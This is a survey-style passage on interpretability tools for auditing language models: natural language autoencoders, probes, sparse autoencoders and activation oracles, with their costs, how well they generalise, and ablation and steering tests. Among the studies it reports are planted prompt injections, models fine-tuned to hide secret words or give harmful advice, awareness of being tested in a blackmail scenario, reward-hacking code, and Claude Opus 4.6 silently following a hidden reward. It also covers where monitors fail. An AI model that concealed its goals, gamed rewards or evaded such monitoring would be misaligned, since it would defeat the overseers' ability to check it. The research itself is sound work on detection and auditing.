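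Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and each of those tokens takes a pass through a model the size of the target. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to describe much longer conversations in full, although such conversations are common in audits. They also rule out describing every token that a model produces during reinforcement learning, where probes or SAEs might still be practical. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), likewise calls large-scale monitoring during training impractical.

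Users therefore have to sample, and may miss what they are looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described 50 random tokens from each response to find out whether Opus 4.6 thought a conversation was a test. In one scenario, which tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, this detected suspicion less often than reading the response did. The model's open remarks about being tested took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so the sample could easily miss them. But even descriptions of tokens right next to those remarks showed no suspicion, so better sampling would not have fully solved the problem.

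### Choosing which tokens to describe

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to find which tokens are worth describing. They used released NLAs for four open models to describe all 4.7 million tokens in four collections of conversations. The descriptions average 130 tokens each. A language model then judged whether each description concerned the threat under audit.

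The description can depend heavily on which token is chosen. In one conversation, an attacker had hidden an instruction inside a film review. At the word "and" in the review, the description gave "tears" as the predicted next word. Thirty tokens later, inside the hidden instruction, the description mentioned a command to discard earlier instructions. Across the four models, tokens inside such instructions were 13 to 66 times as likely to produce a relevant description as other tokens in the same message.

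The researchers tested 13 signals that come from running the target model once, such as its uncertainty about the next token. They compared these with a logistic regression that used only a token's position and its place in the chat format, for example whether it belonged to the system prompt or the user's message. The regression had a higher AUC than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The signals also changed direction between tasks. For example, high uncertainty pointed to relevant tokens when a model was hiding a secret word, but low uncertainty pointed to them when the threat was a hidden instruction.

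The table gives the success rate when the researchers described only 5 percent of the tokens, as a percentage of the rate when they described every token. In the first two columns of figures, success means getting at least one relevant description.

| Task | Random tokens | Chosen by chat format | Chosen by chat format, three relevant descriptions required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
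| Secret words | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Attempts to hijack a model guarding an access code | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The selected tokens scored 81.3 percent on a fourth task, detecting lies. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this lower figure to evidence being spread over the whole conversation. In the access-code task, most tokens already produced a relevant description, so selecting tokens did not improve the result.

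The last column matters for anyone who follows the advice to look for repeated claims, because 5 percent of the tokens often yields too few relevant descriptions to show repetition. The conversations were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so 5 percent was only about 4 to 13 descriptions. Torrielli and colleagues have not yet tested the method on long transcripts of AI agents. The regression learned from descriptions already judged relevant to a known threat, so it would be less helpful to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for, as in the Russian case.

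Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of descriptions by averaging activations instead of selecting among them. They rescale the activations of several neighbouring tokens to length 1 and have the verbalizer describe their mean. With windows of 16 tokens, a 10,000-token conversation needs 625 descriptions instead of 10,000. Averaging works well for information present throughout the window. When Qwen3-8B had invented a result, wider windows made signs of the invention easier to find, until the window extended beyond the invented passage. Secret words became harder to recover as the window grew, because they showed up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn and averaging in other tokens weakened their signal. Training on averaged activations made this decline smaller for wide windows.

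## Testing whether a method generalises

The token selector that Torrielli and colleagues built works best when the threat is already known, and every method in this field has a similar limit. Researchers train each method on particular texts, for particular questions and on a particular model. The method can fail when any of these changes, and each kind of failure needs its own test.

### New inputs

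The usual check on a probe is cross-validation, but its training and test examples come from the same datasets, so a probe that has only learned what those datasets look like will pass. A harder test leaves out a whole dataset. Someone with five datasets trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each has been the test set once. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applies both tests to probes that detect malicious prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, and also adds typos to only the test prompts. In cross-validation without typos, the AUC was 0.998, which doesn't show how well the probe would do on a new dataset.

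A probe's accuracy can fall sharply on data from outside its training datasets. The probes for malicious prompts in *False Sense of Security* (2025) were more than 98 percent accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets, but their accuracy fell by between 15 and 99 percentage points on other datasets.

Other probes have generalised well. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict one of four answer choices on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then applied them to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 67.77 percent without retraining and 67.78 percent after fine-tuning the probe on 19 of the new questions. The probe seems to have lost little in the transfer, though 19 questions may have been too few to improve it.

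*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models and on three benchmarks left out of training. In another example of a high AUC accompanying many misses, the paper reports that a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters scored 0.94 but caught only 30 percent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

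These studies used different models, labels and datasets, so it is hard to say why some probes generalised and others did not. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee that a probe will pass another.

### Whether SAE features make better probes

A probe built from a few SAE features might generalise better to unfamiliar text than one that uses every number in the activation. If each feature stands for one concept, the probe should have fewer accidental patterns to rely on. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on their 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They ran each activation through an SAE's encoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those strengths.

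To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who picks the method with the best AUC on separate validation data and only then looks at the test set. They ran this procedure twice, first with five standard methods and then with SAE probes added, and compared the test scores. Validation data was needed because someone who tries many SAE probes and reports whichever scores best on the test set will find some that do well by chance.

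| Condition | Training data | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced | Slightly lower average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped at random | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted inputs | Standard, with altered test examples | Often worse than logistic regression |

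In the last two conditions, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The shifted inputs came from eight datasets. Some had test examples in another language, while others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters or used harder sentences than those in training.

One of the language tests shows how an SAE probe can fail. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test examples into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages and found that the feature was most active in English and not active at all in French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the text it was based on. Removing features that a language model judged irrelevant to the task improved two of the probes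 on shifted inputs, but the gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline could explain it. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat standard probes on 2.2 percent of datasets. SAE probes won on 19.6 percent when they took each feature's maximum over all tokens while the standard probes still read only the last one. That figure fell to 8.7 percent once the standard probes could also use every token, through attention pooling. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead authors, writing as Subhash and Josh, called these results "substantially more negative" than those in their earlier post.

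SAEs did better in one unusual case. In a well-known dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25 percent of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the single feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did. This may be because a classifier based on one feature has little capacity to learn mistakes in its training labels. However, logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, so the researchers could have found the problem without an SAE.

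In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract property, whether a question is answerable. They used 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, to search a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2. In layer 31, the best single features were about 80 percent accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90 percent for linear probes. Some of this gap comes from the comparison itself, because a probe can weigh every number in the activation, while each SAE classifier used only one feature.

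Outside SQuAD, neither method was consistently better:

- On equations, some of which contained an undefined variable, several features and the linear probe all did well.
- On IDK, a dataset of questions in the style of SQuAD, a few features matched the probe.
- On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the features did badly.
- On questions about the age of a named person, who was either a celebrity or unknown, the probe did badly and a few features did considerably better.

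The dictionary for layer 20 contained good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had selected different ones. Combining several features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere. An auditor with labelled examples from only one domain therefore can't tell which promising features will work in another.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts. They tested generalisation on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). The SAE probes did worse than the linear probes, which worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

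Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reply that such studies test the wrong use of SAEs. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good for discovering unknown ones. The classification studies did all start from a label that researchers had chosen, which favours a method that can learn from labels. These studies can't show whether a dictionary would have revealed something nobody had thought to label.

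But discovery depends on the quality of the dictionary, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a reason to doubt. On synthetic data with known features, three of four current SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. An SAE with these figures could still reveal something unexpected, but its failure to find a feature would be very weak evidence that the feature is absent.

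### New combinations of familiar concepts

Text can also be unfamiliar because it combines known concepts in a new way. Suppose the target model stores three concepts in a toy activation of only two numbers: "nurse" at (0.8, −0.6), "tired" at (0, 1) and "has children" at (−0.6, −0.8). Everyone in the training set is tired, and everyone except the nurses, who are all childless, has children.

| Message from | Activation | Use |
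|---|---|---|
| A tired nurse | (0.8, 0.4) | Training, "nurse" |
| A tired parent who isn't a nurse | (−0.6, 0.2) | Training, "not a nurse" |
| A well-rested nurse with children | (0.2, −1.4) | Test |

A difference-of-means probe uses the difference between the two training activations, (1.4, 0.2), as its direction. The tired nurse scores 1.2 and the tired parent −0.8, so the midpoint is 0.2. The probe classifies both training examples correctly, but it misclassifies the well-rested nurse, who scores 0, even though "nurse" is as strong in that activation as in the tired nurse's.

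The information is still there. If at most two concepts can be active and no strength can be negative, one unit of "nurse" and one of "has children" is the only combination that gives (0.2, −1.4). A method that knows the three directions can find this by searching for the few strengths that rebuild the activation. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, recommend exactly this, under the name of sparse coding. For each activation y, sparse coding solves

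minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the columns of W are the dictionary's directions, h is the list of strengths and ‖h‖₁ is their total size. The objective closely resembles the L1 loss for training an SAE. But an SAE's encoder relies on weights fitted to the combinations that occurred in training, while sparse coding searches again for every activation.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues' case against linear probes extends a result from Garg and colleagues that linear methods need longer activations than nonlinear ones. For a million concepts with 100 active at a time, they estimate that nonlinear recovery needs activations of about 920 numbers and linear recovery needs about 20,000. Many language models have activations of around 4,000 numbers, which would be enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. These figures are rough, since nobody knows how many concepts a real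 model stores.

The researchers tested the argument on synthetic activations, leaving some combinations of concepts out of training. When they gave sparse coding the true dictionary, it was about 97 percent accurate on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With a learned dictionary, it was 92 percent accurate for up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for linear probes, but it was less accurate than the probes at larger scales. SAEs had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any scale.

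The main obstacle was the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions an SAE had learned and replaced its encoder with the slower search. This made little difference because many of the directions were wrong. More training data helped sparse coding learn a good dictionary of 100 concepts but did not close the gap for SAEs. With 5,000 concepts, sparse coding also learned poor directions.

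The methods differ much less on real models. On eight text-classification datasets, using Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 percent accuracy, linear probes 95.6 percent and SAEs 94.6 percent. No combinations of concepts were held out of training in these datasets, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does this. It is therefore still unknown whether linear probes on a real language model often fail in the way the toy probe does. Someone worried about this can run a small version of the test by leaving one combination, such as well-rested nurses, out of the training set and checking the probe on it.

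### New questions

Only a question-answering decoder can take a new question directly. With an SAE, someone with a new question must find a feature that answers it, and the answerability study shows how that search can go wrong.

To test whether a decoder generalises, researchers have to keep whole kinds of question out of training, not just particular wordings. They also need to compare it with a copy of the same model that hasn't been trained as a decoder, since that copy might answer some of the questions correctly anyway. Karvonen and colleagues did both, using 250 texts from each of seven classification datasets. For each text, the decoder received a single activation, taken near the end, and answered a yes/no question in three randomly chosen wordings.

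Activation Oracles did clearly better than the untrained models. They also beat decoders trained only on system-prompt questions. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the second result because system-prompt training includes no classification.

How new the questions were varies a good deal between the datasets:

| Held-out question | Closest question in training |
|---|---|
| "Is this person a male?" | "Am I reading about a male person here?" |
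| Is this headline about Donald Trump, Barack Obama or China? (three datasets) | "Does this text mention London?" |
| "Is this sentence referring to one individual?" | "Is this statement in the present tense?" |
| "Is this article about Sports?" | None close |
| "Is this text written in English?" | None close |

In four of the seven datasets, the oracle had already learned to answer nearly the same question about other texts. The last two rows are better evidence of generalisation, although the oracle had still trained on hundreds of thousands of yes/no questions about single activations from near the end of a text, so the form of the task was not new. The oracle could also answer the headline questions through text inversion, since recovering the word "Trump" is enough.

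A harder test is to ask an oracle for information that isn't in the text, such as facts or secret words that a model learned in fine-tuning. Open-ended questions are also harder, and Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles often answer them vaguely. Success on held-out yes/no questions doesn't predict how well an oracle will answer a question like "What is the model uncertain about?"

Karvonen and colleagues also studied which training data produces this ability. They added the three kinds of data one after another and tracked twelve combinations of model and test. Ten did best with all three kinds, and the other two were within the margin of error of their best. But each addition increased both the variety of the data and the amount, so they trained three more oracles for Qwen3-8B to separate the two:

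| Training set | Examples | Share from nearby-token prediction |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts and classification | 400,000 | None |
| All three kinds, cut down | 400,000 | 60 percent |
| All three kinds, complete | 1 million | 60 percent |

The cut-down mixture beat the first set on most tests, even though it contained far fewer questions with labelled answers. The complete mixture did best overall. The two mixtures differ only in the number of examples, so comparing them isolates the effect of quantity well. The effect of variety is harder to isolate, because nearby-token prediction might help by adding variety or because recovering text from activations is particularly useful practice. Training an oracle with a different third task would help to distinguish these explanations.

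### Altered models

An auditor may receive only a fine-tuned copy of a model, not the original. To test whether a method still works on such a copy, researchers build it on the original model and apply it unchanged to the copy. The method should first pass a test on new inputs to the original model. Otherwise, a failure on the copy could be due to the new inputs rather than the fine-tuning.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a statement is true. It first fits them on the unmodified model's activations for 1,600 statements about cities, translations, number comparisons and general facts. It then leaves each dataset out of the fitting in turn and tests the probe on it, and only then applies the probes to fine-tuned versions of the model.

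Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept in a model's activations. Suppose it moves "nurse" by 35 degrees, from (1, 0, 0) to about (0.82, 0.57, 0), and the probe still uses (1, 0, 0). A nurse whose activation contains two units of "nurse" now scores 1.64 instead of 2. Every nurse's score shrinks by the same factor, so nurses will still mostly rank above other people unless another concept has rotated towards the probe's direction. The AUC may hardly change, but a threshold of 1.8 would now miss this nurse.

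*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on the base models of four families, then applied them to chat and reasoning models built on those base models. The chat models had been trained to follow instructions, and the reasoning models had been trained on another model's outputs. Although this training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, the probes' AUC stayed about the same. However, a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false alarms on their own data.

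There is less evidence on SAEs. The same paper summarises work in which SAEs trained on base models also worked on chat models, with the first version of Gemma 2B as an exception. Even if an SAE generally works on an altered model, the labels of some features could be wrong, so an auditor would have to check them on text from that model.

Decoding is harder than probing because a decoder must interpret the whole activation rather than one direction. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles recovered some facts and secret words from fine-tuned models, but the researchers note that each model had learned only one narrow behaviour, and that ordinary training changes a model in many more ways.

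Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how much worse NLAs reconstruct activations after a model is fine-tuned. They used 20 copies of each of four models, each copy trained to conceal a different secret word. They also calculated how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a change about as large as the normal variation between neutral prompts in the original model.

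| Model | Movement, neutral prompts | Movement, secret-word prompts | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Fine-tuning moved activations most on the prompts related to the secret, the ones an auditor cares about. But the amount of movement doesn't fully explain the losses in FVE. Gemma-3-27B's activations moved a long way with little effect on FVE, while the NLA for Llama lost more FVE for the same amount of movement. The Llama NLA started from a higher FVE, so even its worst results were comparable to those for the original Qwen model. The increases for Qwen don't necessarily mean that the NLA reads the copies better than the original, because FVE here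 divides every error by the original model's variance, and copies with less varied activations could therefore score higher.

An NLA can stop working after heavier training. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B could not usefully reconstruct the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a related model trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code. The linear probes for harmful requests, however, still worked after instruction tuning and distillation. These results are not directly comparable, because a probe needs only one direction to be preserved, whereas reconstruction depends on most of the activation.

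An NLA's descriptions can also reveal a word that a model was fine-tuned to conceal. Torrielli and colleagues used NLAs to describe activations from three copies of each of four models, with each copy trained to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". Between 14 and 27 percent of the descriptions contained the secret word. To rule out text inversion, the researchers looked only at tokens where the text was identical for all three copies of a model and contained none of the words. The descriptions contained the copy's own word at 12 to 25 percent of these tokens and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 percent. The text can't explain this difference, so the words must have come from the activations.

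Those descriptions were of the copies' ordinary activations. If the original model is also available, an NLA can describe the difference between the two models' activations, as oracles have done. NLAs aren't trained on differences, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether they could handle arithmetic on activations. They used analogies such as king − man + woman, whose answer should be "queen". At the word's own token, 80 to 87 percent of the descriptions included the answer, and almost none included the subtracted word. In cases where the third word ("woman") never evoked the answer alone, the answer still appeared 77 to 82 percent of the time.

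Descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word for most of the copies. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it, so an auditor wouldn't need to write a clever prompt or let the copy generate any text. But the activations at these tokens don't depend on what the user writes next, so running more prompts adds no evidence from them. The NLAs mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", even for copies with other secrets, which inflated the results for those words.

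Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in ways that no single word captures. Three copies of Qwen2.5-7B had each learned to give harmful advice on one subject, either finance, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent working from the NLA's descriptions of the differences scored 2.67 out of 5 at identifying what each copy had been taught, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing, and the agent tended to mistake the format for the main finding.

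Further training can adapt an NLA to activation differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used reinforcement learning on analogies and six of the secret-word copies, with a bonus for naming the right word, then tested the NLA on seven copies with other secrets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions naming the secret rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2 percent. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent, and the NLA still didn't name secrets that it had almost never named before. The starting figures are lower than Torrielli and colleagues' 14 to 27 percent, but the two studies used different words and counted different tokens, so the gap doesn't show that NLAs work better on ordinary activations than on differences.

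The table sets each method against the three kinds of change. "No evidence" marks combinations for which no controlled test was found.

| Method | New inputs | New questions | Altered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Ranges from almost no loss to collapse | Needs new labels and training | AUC held on chat and reasoning successors; thresholds need resetting |
| SAE | Often worse than a linear probe | Needs a search for a suitable feature, which can miss good ones | Mostly carries over from base to chat models; no evidence on feature labels |
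| Question-answering decoder | No evidence separate from new questions | Above chance on seven yes/no datasets, four of them close to training | Recovers some hidden facts and words from narrowly fine-tuned copies |
| Description decoder | No evidence | Takes no questions | Works on most lightly fine-tuned copies; failed on a heavily retrained one |

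## Tracing a reading to directions and testing it by intervention

A method can give correct readings of new texts without showing which part of the activation the readings came from, or whether that part affects what the target model does. "Transparency" can mean three things here. The first is a readable output, which a person can understand without further work. The second is a visible direction, which is a vector in activation space that the reading depends on. The third is a demonstrated effect, which means that changing the activation along that vector changed the target model's behaviour as expected from the reading.

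| Method | Readable output | Visible direction | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, for one question | Yes, its weight vector | Only after a separate test |
| SAE | Once someone has labelled the features | Yes, one per feature | Only after a separate test |
| Question-answering decoder | Yes | No | Another method has to supply the vector |
| Description decoder | Yes | Not in the text, but editing the text can produce one | Only after a separate test |

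### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a direction from an activation and lets the target model continue from the result. For a direction d of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (d·h)d

Ablating "nurse" from the ward message's activation, (2, 1.5, 0), leaves (0, 1.5, 0). If the model's replies then stop mentioning hospital shifts, they depended on that direction. Steering adds a direction instead, giving h′ = h + αd. Adding 2 units of "has children" to the original activation gives (2, 1.5, 2). If the model then suggests dishes for children, the direction can influence its replies.

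Either test can mislead. Ablating a direction may change nothing because the model stores the same information elsewhere, and pushing activations far enough along it may cause effects that ordinary activations never do. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of a random vector and check that the output still makes sense.

The result of an ablation also depends on which vector is removed. The nurse probe's weights, w = (1, −0.4, 0.5), are better suited to reading the "nurse" component than to removing it. Ablating along w changes the ward message's activation to about (1.01, 1.90, −0.50). The probe's score falls from 1.0 to −0.4, so it no longer detects a nurse, but about half of the "nurse" component remains. If the model's replies stayed the same, someone might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the user's job.

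Steering with an SAE often means clamping a feature, which is fixing its strength at a chosen value. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) first calculate the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ, where h is the activation and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. They then change only that feature's strength, rebuild the activation and add e back, which preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the strength changes from f to α, the result is h + (α − f)d, where d is the feature's direction.

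### Features that move the probe but not the model

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features a probe reads are the ones the target model uses. They asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements as "True" or "False" and instructed it to answer incorrectly. One direction in the model's activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Ablating that whole direction at layer 20 changed the model's answer for 18.1 percent of the statements. The direction affects the answers, but far less than one might expect from its AUC.

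The researchers then used an SAE with 16,384 features to find out which parts of the direction mattered. The simplest way is to rank features by the size of w·d, which measures how closely a feature's direction d aligns with the probe. This ignores whether the feature is active. For the toy nurse probe, "doctor" has a w·d of 1.0, as high as "nurse", but it is inactive in the ward message and adds nothing to the score. "Tired" has a w·d of only −0.4, but its strength is 1.5, so it lowers the score by 0.6.

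Another ranking used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only two of their top 16 features. The table shows the effect of ablating different sets of 16 features.

| Features ablated | Model's answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score, counting strength | 17.6% | 39.9% |
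| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its score over three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. They made up more of the activation's length, 13.9 percent compared with 5.7, so the size of the change doesn't explain why they changed fewer answers. The random features are a weak control because few SAE features are active on any one token, so removing 16 at random usually takes almost nothing out of the activation.

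Even features that change a model's behaviour may not do what the probe's name implies. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated the features high in both rankings on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40.3 to 33.0 percent. These features evidently push the model towards answering "True", and removing them did not make it more honest. The experiment covers one task and one layer of one model, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks, layers or models.

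### Dividing a probe's score between the features and the error

SAE features can explain a probe only if the SAE's reconstruction preserves what the probe reads. Since h = ĥ + e, the score divides into two parts:

w·h + b = (w·ĥ + b) + w·e

With one feature allowed, the toy SAE reconstructed the ward message as ĥ = (1.44, 1.92, 0), leaving an error of e = (0.56, −0.42, 0). The nurse probe's bias is −0.4, so the parts are

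w·ĥ + b = 1.44 − 0.768 − 0.4 = 0.272

w·e = 0.56 + 0.168 = 0.728

The parts add up to the original score of 1.0. The error accounts for 7.8 percent of the activation's squared length but 73 percent of the score. This can happen because SAE training reduces the total error, not the error along any particular probe's weights. The split also depends on which part we assign the bias to. If we leave the bias out, the error's share is 52 percent.

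Suppose we ablate "tired nurse", the only active feature. Nothing remains of the reconstruction, so the probe scores it at −0.4, meaning "not a nurse". But ablating the feature from the raw activation leaves the reconstruction error, which the probe scores at 0.728 − 0.4 = 0.328, still meaning "nurse".

Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern in a side experiment on Qwen3-8B. They used a published reward-hacking probe that distinguishes correct code from code that hard-codes answers to the visible tests. The probe's margin was 3.84 on the raw activations. The SAE reconstruction kept 1.00 of that margin (26 percent), and the other 2.84 (74 percent) was in the reconstruction error. They then trained a sparse mask to select the features that best reproduced the probe's score. Ablating the top 50 features flipped 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1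 percent on the raw activations.

The flips are in the probe's predictions, not in the code that Qwen3-8B writes, so they don't show whether the features affect the model's behaviour. They do show that someone who looked only at reconstructions would have named 50 features as the basis of a probe that hardly depends on them. Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking that the SAE preserves the probe's signal before interpreting any ablation. High overall similarity between h and ĥ doesn't establish this, since their cosine similarity is 0.96 even in the toy case.

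### A direction that matches no single feature

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used it to look for SAE features that matched a probe for whether Gemma-3-1B-Instruct was processing a test or ordinary use. The best match had a cosine of 0.198, so it accounts for about 4 percent of the squared length of the probe's direction (0.198² ≈ 0.04).

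The features that matched best on the test side responded to text such as digits and capital letters. Among the features whose strength differed most between tests and ordinary use, one responded to the layout of questions and answers. The property may be spread over many features, or the probe may be partly detecting format, as Devbunova found with a similar probe. A low cosine with each individual feature is consistent with both explanations. Nayan and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

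Their other experiments show that a model can contain information without using it well. When they rewrote prompts for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the accuracy of its answers about whether it was being tested fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. A probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones.

A failed steering test is also weak evidence that a model doesn't use a direction. When three models judged whether a conversation was a test, steering at one layer changed the AUC of their judgments by at most 0.017. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering at three layers at once lowered the AUC from 0.676 to 0.552, while a random vector at the same layers changed it by 0.009. Steering at more layers probably strengthened the effect, but the three-layer test used a different model, which could account for some of the difference.

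### Do SAE features steer better than simple baselines?

Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering, in 2025. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the user's instruction and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a 0 on any of the three gives 0. Steering with SAE features scored poorly. Telling the model in a prompt to include the concept worked much better, and so did other simple baselines.

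In their 2026 reply, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the problem lay largely in how people had chosen and labelled the features. AxBench used labels from Neuronpedia that had been written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag and seldom in others, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features.

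On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but prompting did better. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts, while the new features represented simpler topics and had passed a selection process. Prompting scored higher on the new topics than on the original ones, which suggests that the new topics were easier.

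Easier topics don't explain the whole improvement. With the new labels, features scored close to prompting on the rating for including the concept, whereas with Neuronpedia's labels they had scored far below it. One selection step tested each feature's effect on the model's output, but leaving it out made little difference, so features chosen only by what activated them often had the effect expected from their labels. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that most features they examined responded to one thing and promoted another. The two studies chose their features differently, and a close match with a common topic may be a good sign that a feature will steer as expected.

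Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it over prompting in production. Steering can still be used to test an SAE reading. If strengthening a feature produces what its label describes, that confirms the label, even if a prompt steers the model better.

### Editing a description and steering with the difference

An NLA's description doesn't show which directions it relied on, but the NLA's reconstructor can turn text back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this to test a description. They change a claim in it, reconstruct an activation from each version, and subtract:

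Δ = R(z_edit) − R(z_orig)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Suppose the reconstructor turns "A tired nurse wants a quick recipe" into (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), and the same sentence with "teacher" into (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The difference is (−0.6, 0, 0). The reconstructor wrongly added 0.1 units of "has children" both times, so that error cancels in the difference. The ward message's activation has length 2.5, so steering with α = 0.8 subtracts 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 units of "nurse" and leaves (0, 1.5, 0).

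In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ended the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

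The vector could have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, whatever Opus had planned. Another experiment addresses this. A system prompt indicated that the model would be rewarded for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions of a token at the end of the reward rule, averaged the resulting difference over five descriptions, and steered Opus with it. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

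This is better evidence, since the edit replaced one word and did not tell the model to choose an odd number. It supports only the descriptions' claim about reward. Successful steering also doesn't prove that the original description was accurate, because the reconstructor might produce an effective "penalty" vector from almost any text about penalties. Making the same edit at a token where the NLA doesn't mention rewards would help check this.

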